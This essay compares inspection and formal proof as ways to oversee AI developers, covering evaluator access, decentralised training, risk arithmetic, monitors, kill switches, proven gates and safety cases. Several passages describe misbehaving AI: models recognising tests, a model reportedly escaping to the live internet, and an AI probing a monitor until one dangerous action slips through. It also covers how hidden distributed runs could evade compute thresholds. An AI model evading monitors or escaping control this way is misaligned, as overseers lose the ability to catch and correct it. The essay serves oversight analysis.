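Inspectors can get some warning that a model recognises tests by counting how often its written reasoning mentions them. The count is only a lower limit, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Tests of different kinds help more than extra tests of the same kind, especially if they come from teams that don't share methods. Inspectors can also look inside the model instead of relying on its behaviour.

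Inspectors can also measure their own performance, using the same method as the testers who carried fake weapons through airports. In 2025 Anthropic deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth could use the model but had no access to its weights or training data. This is one of the few real detection rates in AI inspection, although three out of four is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 99%. It also applies only to a flaw that the developer planted, in a model far less capable than those of late 2026. Still, the result suggests that access to weights and training data makes a big difference.

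### What access inspectors have now

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to a model to evaluate it, and fine the developer. An Illinois law will require audits from 2028. Neither law gives anyone the right to count chips worldwide.

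In the United States as a whole, access depends mostly on companies' promises. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month several companies signed the White House accord, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke its pledge would be embarrassed but not penalized.

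The first evaluators have since started work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says that it cannot publish all its safety information because some would be useful to criminals or competitors, but that evaluators can examine this material and report their conclusions.

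On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, which he reads as promising the access an employee would have. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks this may well be true, but he worries that the company is retreating from Altman's stronger promise and hopes the agreements are a first step towards keeping it.

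Evaluators' freedom to publish is as important as their access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to conclude and publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over whole reports but would remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

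Evaluators' freedom to report limits on their access affects whether a loss of access goes unnoticed. The IAEA could warn the world about Iran because it was free to say which sites its inspectors could no longer enter. An evaluator who reports that a developer withheld the training data gives readers a similar warning. If the developer can delete that sentence, readers may mistake the report for one based on full access. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, therefore asks evaluators to be open about the nature of their access as well as their methods and findings. It also asks that each company have several evaluating organisations, that the company neither own them nor tie their pay to their findings, and that they publish their disagreements. Several organisations would be less likely to all miss the same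 thing, provided that they don't all use the same tests.

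## Which failure is worse when many developers act separately

Outside evaluators can work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the two companies let them in. If 200 organisations were developing powerful AI, many might not let evaluators in, and regulators might not have heard of some of them. The third premise of the argument for inspection is that, in such a world, a gradual and measurable loss of protection is better than a silent and complete one. Whether this is true depends partly on the kind of decentralisation, which can mean rival companies and states, models that anyone can download, or training runs spread over distant computers.

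### Many companies and states

More and more organisations can train a large model. The Standard's *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* (2026) lists three from China: Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion each. ByteDance was reportedly training one with up to 10 trillion, although Reuters could not verify this. Size is only a rough guide to a model's ability, but all four companies could be subject to inspection.

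Some developers are neither big companies nor governments. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run that uses computing power donated by a charitable foundation. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them at a time, and it is learning from 18 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

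*6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴*

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the donated run is about an eighth as large. The run is unusually easy to inspect because the project publishes its code, experiments and training logs, so having many developers does not necessarily mean having many secret projects.

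A single company may also divide a training run among several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this distributed training and reserves "decentralised training" for runs with no central coordinator. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Inspectors would have more buildings to visit but would still deal with one company.

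At the frontier, then, inspectors can still draw up a fairly short list of developers. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls on chips help, because the fewer countries with large numbers of AI chips, the fewer governments have to join an agreement for it to work.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can modify a published model, and how much this matters depends on how good the published models are. Epoch AI found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best downloadable models were four months behind the frontier on average. For each day, it took the best downloadable model and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The lag was six months when the downloadable model had to score higher, rather than just not significantly lower. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

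The true lag is probably longer. Epoch's researchers note that leading companies don't always release their best models, and that downloadable models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate.

The gap in hacking ability is similar. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks, so it was four to seven months behind. Earlier open models had trailed by six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for the next version, GLM-5.3, in October. It also describes an experiment in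 which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. The attacks covered six releases and cost about $1,000 each.

Rules have mostly focused on closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models' cyber risks apparently leaves out open ones. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive defends publishing models openly, arguing that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

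Neither inspectors nor a proof rule can recall published weights. Kryś and colleagues still see an opportunity for control, because running a powerful model at scale requires specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres. However, *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many small installations might together do as much computing as one large one while each stays too small to notice. It relies instead on controls in the chips themselves, which work only if chip makers build them in.

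### Training over the internet

Anyone with suitable equipment could join the training run for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. In their March report, *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the run as the largest of its kind at the time. Each participant had at least eight advanced chips. In each round, participants trained their own copies of the model for 30 steps, compressed the changes more than 146-fold and uploaded them, and then all combined the selected changes. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023.

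By the same rule of thumb, this run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that internet training runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch thinks they are unlikely to catch up that soon, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips. A network as powerful as Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could complete a run about as big as GPT-4's in 100 days. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could complete a run that would still have been at the frontier in 2025.

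The same techniques help people avoid rules that apply above a certain amount of computing. A developer could split a run among several cloud companies, each seeing only a small job. Kryś and colleagues note that the computers in an earlier run over the internet communicated only once every 38 minutes, and that the organisers could have varied the timing to hide the pattern. The cloud companies would have to share information to detect such a run. Scher and Thiergart add that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a forbidden run, so inspectors might need to watch even fairly small data centres. The six-layer scheme of Baker and colleagues covers projects that use thousands of chips for months and deliberately excludes smaller ones.

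*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, inspectors could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade. It also cites Mueller, a sceptic who sees AI computing as "just distributed computing" and thinks controlling all of that is unrealistic at best. Kryś and colleagues are less pessimistic, because the new methods reduce the communication between chips but not the number of chips needed, and may even increase the computing required. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run split among 10,000 groups of chips might need six times as much computing for the same result.

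Training over the internet also involves some central control. The participants in *Covenant-72B* exchanged their work through storage provided by one company, Cloudflare, which a government could have contacted if it wanted to stop the run. The organisers also used a validator to test samples of the participants' work, check whether it improved the model, and penalise anyone whose work seemed to be copied. These checks protected the quality of the model, not the public, but they show that open participation and inspection can coexist when participants want their contributions accepted.

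### Testing the case for inspection

Suppose inspectors regularly visit 200 developers and ten of them begin to refuse entry. The inspectors know which ten, they can still visit the other 190, and governments have a chance to respond before things get worse. If all 200 relied on the same flawed proof, there would be no such warning. This is the most persuasive case for inspection, but it depends on some assumptions about AI that may not hold.

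Inspectors can see the decline only if they know how many developers there are. If they can visit 190 of the 200 they know about, they will report 95% coverage, but if there are another 50 they have never heard of, the true figure is 76%. A list of big companies may be nearly complete, but nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded a model and is modifying it at home.

A missed violation also may not stay local. If inspectors overlook a dangerous model and its developer publishes the weights, people all over the world can have it within hours, whereas overlooking a store of nerve gas in one country doesn't give nerve gas to people elsewhere. The failure is then as widespread as a flaw in a shared proof checker, and harder to repair.

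Governments may also have little time to make corrections. The lag of downloadable models is roughly how long they have after a capability appears at a few companies before it is available to everyone. If the lag is four to seven months, an annual inspection like the International Atomic Energy Agency's would often come too late. Inspectors who find a problem at a frontier company may still have time to warn hospitals and software makers, even if they can't stop the capability from spreading.

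### Testing the case for proof

George Necula designed proof-carrying code for people who want to run a program without trusting whoever wrote it. An example is a network operator who lets customers install small programs that sort incoming data. The operator worries that one of them might read or overwrite other people's data. The procedure is:

1. The operator publishes a safety rule, such as that a program may use only its own part of the memory.
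2. The customer writes a program and a proof that it obeys the rule, and sends both.
3. The operator's computer works out from the program what statement would have to be true for it to obey the rule.
4. A small proof checker tests whether the proof establishes that statement. If it does, the program may run.

If someone tampers with the program on the way, the statement in step 3 will generally change and the old proof will no longer establish it. If the proof still establishes the new statement, the altered program also obeys the rule. Either way, the operator doesn't need to know who wrote the program or what they intended.

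Certificates suit a world of many developers because checking them for 200 developers takes more computing time than checking one, but no visits or diplomacy. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that parties who don't trust each other could audit such assurances independently. They might also use cryptography to show that a model has a certain property without revealing anything else about it, which would avoid the secrecy problems that inspectors face. Ammann also expects developers to reuse world models and specifications, which would reduce both the cost per system and the temptation to avoid the rule.

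The network operator can check the certificate against the program itself, but a government that receives a certificate for a model on a foreign company's computers does not have the model to check. Dickson asks how the government would know that "the machine described by the proof is this machine". Ammann proposes tying the certificate to the system cryptographically, using special hardware. She accepts that people must then be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Somebody will probably have to inspect the hardware in person to establish that.

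The claim that proof needs no inspectorate has a bigger problem. In Necula's scheme, the proof protects the person who checks it. An operator who skips the check endangers their own network, so nobody has to force them to check. But a developer who runs an unproven AI system may mainly endanger other people.

Sometimes the potential victim can insist on a proof. A bank could refuse to connect an AI agent to its payment system without one, just as the network operator refuses unproven programs. A company that makes DNA to order might do the same, but only if it cared about the people a virus could infect. A hospital, however, has no chance to demand a proof from someone who uses a downloaded model to write an attack on it. Preventing that would take a law and people to enforce it, or the kind of chip that Tegmark and Omohundro propose, which runs nothing without a proof. Even then, the millions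 of ordinary AI chips that people already own would still run programs without one.

### A model with 200 developers

A simple calculation shows how the number of developers affects each regime. It assumes there is a way to write safety proofs for powerful AI systems, which advocates of proof don't yet have.

Suppose each of N developers has a probability v of breaking the rules in a given year, and inspectors detect each violation with probability d. If developers act independently and so do the inspectors' mistakes, the probability of at least one missed violation is:

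*1 − (1 − v(1 − d))ᴺ*

With v at 5%, this gives:

| Developers | Inspectors detect 90% | Inspectors detect 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 18% |
| 200 | 63% | 98% |

Going from 10 developers to 200 raises the risk from 5% to 63%, even though the inspectors' detection rate, the number they would probably publish, is still 90%. To keep the risk at 5% with 200 developers, they would have to detect 99.5% of violations.

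Now suppose all the developers rely on the same proof, which has a 2% chance of containing a flaw. The probability of any failure is 2%, whether there are 10 developers or 200, but a flaw would expose all of them at once. With 200 developers, the expected number exposed is 200 × 0.02 = 4, while the expected number of violations missed by inspection at 90% detection is 200 × 0.005 = 1. Inspection is therefore far more likely to fail somewhere, but has fewer failures on average.

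That comparison slightly understates how well proof does, because an exposed system may still behave well, as the water tank did with a slightly larger inflow. If fewer than a quarter of the exposed developers would have dangerous systems, the expected number of failures is below one, and proof does better on both measures. But all 200 may count as failures if an attacker can exploit the flaw everywhere.

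So far every developer has used the proof. Suppose instead that each has a 5% chance of ignoring the rule, and that a developer who ignores it has a 10% chance of building a dangerous system. Each developer then has a 0.5% chance of building a dangerous system outside the rule, the same as the chance of a missed violation at 90% detection. With 200 developers, the chance that at least one does so is again 63%. The possible flaw in the proof raises the overall chance of a dangerous system only to 64%.

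This removes most of the advantage of proof, and a better proof would not restore it. Cutting the chance of a flaw from 2% to 0.02% would lower the total risk by less than a percentage point, while cutting the share of developers who ignore the rule from 5% to 0.5% would lower it from 64% to about 11%.

Developers who ignore a proof rule would probably hide from inspectors too. If inspectors never find them, and the other 95% of developers behave as in the first calculation, the risk under inspection rises from 63% to 86%. To lower it to 64%, the risk under the proof regime, inspectors would have to catch about 93% of the dangerous developers in hiding. The record of secret nuclear programmes gives little reason to expect them to catch that many. But they can at least search for these developers, while a proof rule without inspectors provides no way to do so.

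All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the rates behind them.

### How many failures it takes

Which regime is better depends heavily on whether one failure is enough for a catastrophe. If a single missed violation could start a pandemic, the regimes should be compared by their chance of at least one failure, which is 63% for inspection and 2% for a proof that everyone uses. The inspectors' failures may be gradual and local, but there are too many chances for one to occur.

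Other disasters require several failures at once. If a cyberattack disables one hospital, ambulances can take patients to another. If it disables every hospital in the region, they can't. The table compares the two regimes with 200 developers, assuming that a flaw in the proof makes all of their systems fail together:

| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Inspection, 90% detection | Shared proof, 2% chance of a flaw |
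|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 2% |
| 2 | 26% | 2% |
| 3 | 8% | 2% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 2% |

The two regimes are about equally safe when a catastrophe takes four failures. When it takes more, inspection is much safer, because that many independent mistakes rarely happen in the same year. The third premise is therefore plausible for disasters in which many failures together overwhelm society, but on these figures it is wrong for disasters that a single failure can cause. People who worry about engineered pandemics could reasonably prefer a different regime from people who worry about widespread computer failures.

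### Shared blind spots and separate proofs

Inspectors' mistakes may be correlated. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all violators have found a trick that defeats the inspectors, and that otherwise the inspectors catch everyone. On average, they still catch 90% of violations and miss one. But the probability of missing any violation falls from 63% to 10%, and when they do miss, they miss about ten at once. Inspection then fails much as a shared proof does. This could happen if all the inspectors used the same tests and new models learned to recognise them. Violations may also cluster, since many developers might start cheating at the same time if the detection rate fell below the level that deters them.

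Developers' proofs need not have the same flaws. If each of the 200 developers wrote its own proof, with its own 2% chance of a flaw, the expected number of exposed developers would still be four. But the probability of at least one flawed proof would be 98%, compared with 2% for a single shared proof. Separate proofs would prevent all the developers from being exposed at once, but they would be far worse than a shared one where one failure is enough to cause serious harm.

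Another advantage of sharing is that 200 developers have a reason to check the same assumptions, but attackers also have more to gain from breaking them. Using different software does not guarantee independence against someone who looks for weaknesses in all of it. For example, the false Collatz proof got past both Lean and Nanoda.

### Time to correct a failure

Inspectors usually get more than one chance to catch a violation. Suppose a violation does harm only if it goes undetected for several visits in a row, perhaps because the project takes years. At 90% detection per visit, the probability that at least one of the 200 developers has a violation that escapes every visit is 63% with one visit, about 10% with two and 1% with three. If the project is slow enough for three visits, inspection is safer than the shared proof even when one failure would be catastrophic.

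This is the best argument for inspection when there are many developers, and it doesn't depend on anyone measuring a gradual decline. But it assumes that each visit has an independent chance of catching a violation. A developer who has hidden a data centre from inspectors once will probably hide it the same way on the next visit, and then the risk could stay close to 63%.

A flaw in a shared proof can be quick to fix but slow to find. Once someone finds a flaw in a proof checker, its developers can send everyone a corrected version, and a program can recheck all 200 certificates. Until then, nothing in the regime's routine work prompts anyone to look for it. The flaw in Wi-Fi's security, for example, lasted 14 years.

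The time available also differs between the three forms of decentralisation. A large company's training run may last for months in a building that inspectors can return to. A run over the internet may also take months, but inspectors would first have to find the participants. After a developer publishes a model's weights, inspectors cannot retrieve the copies by visiting the developer, and a corrected proof protects only the people who choose to use it.

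## Using proof and inspection to cover each other's failures

Regulators can use proof and inspection together. A proof about a physical machine is of little use until somebody has checked that it describes the actual machine. Inspectors who leave instruments at a developer's site need to know that the readings are true. If each regime needs the other, the common argument for inspection is wrong to assume that regulators must choose between them. But combining them adds much safety only if they fail for different reasons.

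### Matching the proof to the machine

Suppose a company sells a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it cannot make certain viruses. Dickson grants, for the sake of argument, that a computer could check the proof's logic. The buyer would still have to check that the transistors and wiring match the design in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or backdoors. That would probably mean taking the machine apart and comparing it with the full design, and Dickson doubts that even this could confirm every detail. If the product is a chatbot on a distant server, the user has nothing to take apart. He concludes that proofs about deployed systems need intensive, continuous physical inspection, and he expected frontier companies to refuse it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in outside evaluators, which is much less intrusive than dismantling servers.

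The cryptographic link between certificate and machine that Ammann proposes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* could work as follows:

1. The verifier approves a program and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The certificate includes this fingerprint.
2. The chip maker puts a secret key inside each chip and publishes a matching public key.
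3. When a chip loads a program, it computes the fingerprint again and signs it with the secret key.
4. A regulator anywhere in the world uses the public key to check the signature, and compares the fingerprint with the one in the certificate.

A regulator could check thousands of machines a day this way without visiting any of them. The check would catch the installer who loaded an old version of the water tank's program. It would not show that the chip calculates correctly or that the tank's gauge works, and it would fail if someone extracted the secret key and used it to sign false reports.

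Ammann's reply therefore reduces the inspection that Dickson asks for, but doesn't remove it. Inspectors would examine the chip's design and a sample of finished chips, and then rely on protection against tampering, much as nuclear inspectors measure a container once and then rely on the seal. As with missing chips, a small random sample would probably reveal that a factory had secretly altered 1% of its chips, if the inspectors could recognise the alteration. They might have to destroy each chip they sampled to look inside. Sampling helps less with a flaw in the design, because the inspectors might not recognise the flaw even though every chip would have it.

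### Making a proof fail with a warning

An inspector who visits the water tank once a year will probably not see a gardener put a hose through the hatch. A runtime monitor could detect the hose even if nobody had anticipated one. According to the world model, the level rises by at most 50 litres between readings when the valve is open, and not at all when it is closed. The monitor compares each new reading with these predictions. If the level rises while the valve is closed, the world model is wrong and the monitor sounds an alarm. If the town is using more water than the hose supplies, the level falls and the monitor doesn't sound an alarm, but the tank isn't about to overflow.

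The monitor would miss a stuck gauge because the world model allows any rise from zero to 50 litres, so a constant reading never contradicts it. A second gauge of a different type would help. The monitor would also miss a mistake in the specification. If the tank's walls can hold only 900 litres, every reading looks normal until the walls split.

Monitors can do harm too. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an American Airlines flight in May 1997 on which the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, because the designers had considered such a roll implausible. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, as its specification required, and the cockpit's instrument displays went blank for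 a while just when the pilots needed them most.

Designers who worry about false alarms may make the opposite mistake and suppress real warnings. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The computer that controlled fuel transfers was working out the right commands but could not send them. A separate device measured the fuel and could warn of a low level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms.

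AI developers already use monitors, though these look for suspicious behaviour rather than departures from a formal world model. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a model's escape to the live internet within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

An alarm is more useful if it triggers a safe response. In a simplex architecture, a simple fallback controller takes over from a complicated one before it is too late. In the version Ammann describes, engineers don't have to prove that the complicated controller is safe, only that the fallback can still rescue the system after the complicated controller's next few steps.

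Suppose an AI controls the tank's valve, which now takes three minutes to close. The fallback closes the valve. Up to 150 litres can flow in while it closes, so the fallback keeps the level within 1,000 litres if it takes over at 850 or less. The AI can raise the level by at most 50 litres a minute, so each minute the system checks whether the level is at most 800. If it is, the AI keeps control for another minute. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The proof holds regardless of what the AI decides or how it decides.

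The fallback protects against bad decisions by the AI, but it relies on the same world model. If the valve really takes six minutes to close, the tank may overflow. A fallback also needs a safe state to move to, which for a water tank is a closed valve. For an electrical grid, which Ammann considers a good application, switching everything off would itself be a disaster, so the fallback has to be a simpler way of running the grid. A fallback also can't take back a message an AI has already sent.

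Permission that expires protects against a different problem: a safeguard can stop working without anyone noticing. A smoke alarm with a dead battery stays quiet. If the cooker worked only while it received a signal from the alarm, a dead battery would turn off the cooker, and the household would soon find out. Similarly, an AI chip could be designed to run a model only while it held a current licence, which the regulator would renew after each successful inspection. A developer that shut the inspectors out would lose the use of its chips when their licences expired.

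OpenAI introduced something similar for its own research in November 2026. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an identity number from a central service called Control Room. When the job requests output from a model, the computers running the model first check with Control Room that the job still has permission. If Control Room is unavailable, they refuse every request. The model may keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after someone decides to stop a job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and that the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes someone to notice the problem and decide to act.

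Expiry also helps to repair a shared failure. If 200 developers rely on a proof checker that has a bug, the regulator can refuse to renew any certificate until a corrected checker has accepted it. Without expiry, each developer could keep using the old certificate. However, the regulator can refuse renewal only for a reason it knows about. A licence doesn't prevent harm that happens before it expires, or stop someone from running copied weights on chips that don't require one. Licensing also adds a risk, since a fault in the licensing service could stop every system that depends on it. Regulators would face pressure to make licences last longer.

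Finally, regulators could require several proof checkers to accept each certificate. The earlier figure of one shared miss in a million came from multiplying two miss rates of one in 1,000. Littlewood and Rushby warn against this because experiments have shown that separately developed programs cannot be assumed to fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of invalid proofs use a complicated construction, and that each checker independently misses a tenth of these and no others. Each checker still misses one invalid proof in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same one in 10,000, a hundred times as often as multiplying the overall rates suggests.

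The second checker would still cut misses tenfold, which is well worth some extra computing time. It would not catch a mistake in the world model or the specification, since both checkers check the same theorem. It also gives less protection against attackers, as the false Collatz proof showed.

### Proofs about the inspectors' instruments

An instrument that measures a data centre's computing sits in a building the developer controls, so the developer may be able to tamper with it, and the developer may fear that its code or weights will leak through the instrument. A proof could help with both concerns. If the instrument's program provably sends out only a single yes or no each day, the developer can check the proof and worry less about leaks, and the inspectors can check that "yes" means what they think it does. For instance, Ammann suggests an assurance that a cluster of computers used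 no more than an agreed number of operations to train a model.

Tegmark and Omohundro's provably compliant hardware comes with a proof that it obeys a given specification. Their examples include AI chips that work only in a certain place, stop working after a certain date, or let someone slow them down or switch them off remotely. Sensors in the hardware would detect tampering and erase its secret keys. An opened chip could no longer sign reports, and the regulator would notice that the reports had stopped. As with any proof, this depends on a model of what an attacker can do. If someone found a way to read the keys without triggering the sensors, the chip would keep producing valid signatures.

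A more specific proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would put each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small processor that monitors the chip and blocks anything that breaks the rules. The design is flexible because an agreed software update could change the rules. This would suit AI better than a fixed limit on computing power, which better algorithms soon make obsolete. But anyone who controlled the updates would control the chips, so the update procedure would also need very good protection.

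Ammann argues that flexHEG could tie certificates to machines but does not claim that it already does. Even a finished design would not cover existing chips.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards cybersecurity and microelectronics, which brings it closer to the fields that would produce verified hardware for inspections. Ammann argues that verified hardware is necessary for almost any application that needs strong assurance, including the oversight of AI computing. Proving that a small processor enforces a rule is a far more modest goal than proving that a general-purpose AI is harmless, and it resembles the work on compilers and protocols in which proof has done well. The programme's first contribution to AI safety may therefore be better instruments for inspectors rather than a proof about a powerful AI.

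### Two safeguards, one of them possibly perfect

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The main one uses about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. Its target was at most one failure per 1,000 times the reactor needed to shut down. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it may have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby show how to estimate the safety of such a pair.

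An AI developer might combine a monitor and a gate in the same way. The monitor is an AI that reads each action an agent proposes and stops those that look dangerous. The gate is a small program with a proof that it blocks every action outside an approved list. Let p be the probability that the monitor misses a randomly chosen dangerous action, and q the probability that the gate is imperfect, meaning that it would let at least one dangerous action through.

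If the monitor catches the action, no harm follows. If the gate is perfect, no harm follows whatever the monitor does. Harm therefore requires both a miss by the monitor and an imperfect gate. Once p is known, learning that the gate has a hole somewhere tells us nothing more about whether the monitor will miss this particular action, so we can multiply the two probabilities. If p is 10⁻³ and q is 10⁻²:

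*P(both fail) ≤ p × q = 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵*

The true figure is probably lower, because even an imperfect gate would block many of the actions that the monitor misses.

This multiplication is valid, though it was not for the two proof checkers, because two fallible checkers can both fail on the same difficult input, while no input can defeat a perfect gate. The gate's advantage grows with use. Over a million dangerous actions, a pair of ordinary safeguards that let through one in 100,000 would almost certainly let at least one through. With the gate, that chance is at most 1% however many actions there are, because there is a 99% chance that the gate has no hole.

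The result holds only if each safeguard can stop the action alone, which the fuel warning on the A340 could not do. "Perfect" must also mean that the gate never lets through a dangerous action, even one its specification allows. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a valid proof does not make the gate perfect. If someone puts a dangerous action on the approved list, the proof is still valid but the gate is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for suitable systems, but admit that nobody has experience of estimating q.

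The bound also assumes that dangerous actions arrive at random. An attacker, or an AI that wants to get past the safeguards, can keep trying until it finds an action that the monitor misses. In the worst case, p becomes 1 and the bound rises to q, which is 1%. Against such an opponent, the monitor may only delay a dangerous action, and the proven gate matters more.

The most important condition is that the two safeguards don't share a fault. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding C, the probability of a fault common to both, and assuming that such a fault always leads to failure:

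*P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q*

If C is 10⁻⁵, the bound doubles to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends claiming nothing lower than 10⁻⁵ for common faults. With C at that limit, reducing p and q to 10⁻⁴ each would cut their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵.

Now suppose that the monitor and the gate both run on the same design of chip, and there is a 1% chance that the design has a flaw through which an attacker can disable both. The bound becomes:

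*0.01 + (0.99 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.01*

This is 1,000 times the original figure, and neither a better monitor nor a better proof would noticeably reduce it. Ord and colleagues' formula gave the same result for a single proof.

People's doubts about the two safeguards may also be connected. If the monitor fails in testing, an assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the dangers at all, and so lose confidence in the gate. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) offers a way to handle this, summarised as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that q is, they can be at least 85% confident that the bound on failure is below 10⁻⁸. The remaining 15% doubt is large for a system that could cause a catastrophe. A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modelling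 the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, studies a "quasi-perfect" safeguard and still treats dependence between an assessor's beliefs as a problem.

### Recording what each claim rests on

With so many safeguards, somebody has to keep track of why people believe that the whole system is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers do the same. A safety case begins with the events to avoid and how often each would be tolerable, and then sets out the claims and evidence that are supposed to rule them out. For the original water tank, part of it might look like this:

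| Claim | What it rests on | What would reveal that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The controller opens the valve only at 940 litres or less | A proof, accepted by two checkers | A bug report about either checker |
| The tank is running the proven program | A signed report from the chip | A fingerprint that doesn't match |
| At most 50 litres a minute flow in | The pipe's data sheet and a runtime monitor | A faster rise in the level |
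| The gauge is accurate | A monthly inspection | A difference from the inspector's own measurement |
| The tank can safely hold 1,000 litres | The builder's word | Nothing, until the walls split |

The last row shows the main benefit, which is that engineers learn where to add a test or an inspection. If the third column is empty or depends on an accident, the failure would be silent. Littlewood and Rushby also recommend choosing what to monitor from the claims in the safety case. For the A340, these would surely have included how the fuel should be distributed among the tanks. Monitoring the distribution could have given a warning much earlier than waiting for a tank to run low. But a safety case can't include a row for an assumption that nobody has noticed.

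OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

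The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups OpenAI's guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would track whether a model recognises tests and block it if it exceeded set limits. They would also log agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter afterwards. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The article also says a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. The automatic pause works like an expiring licence.

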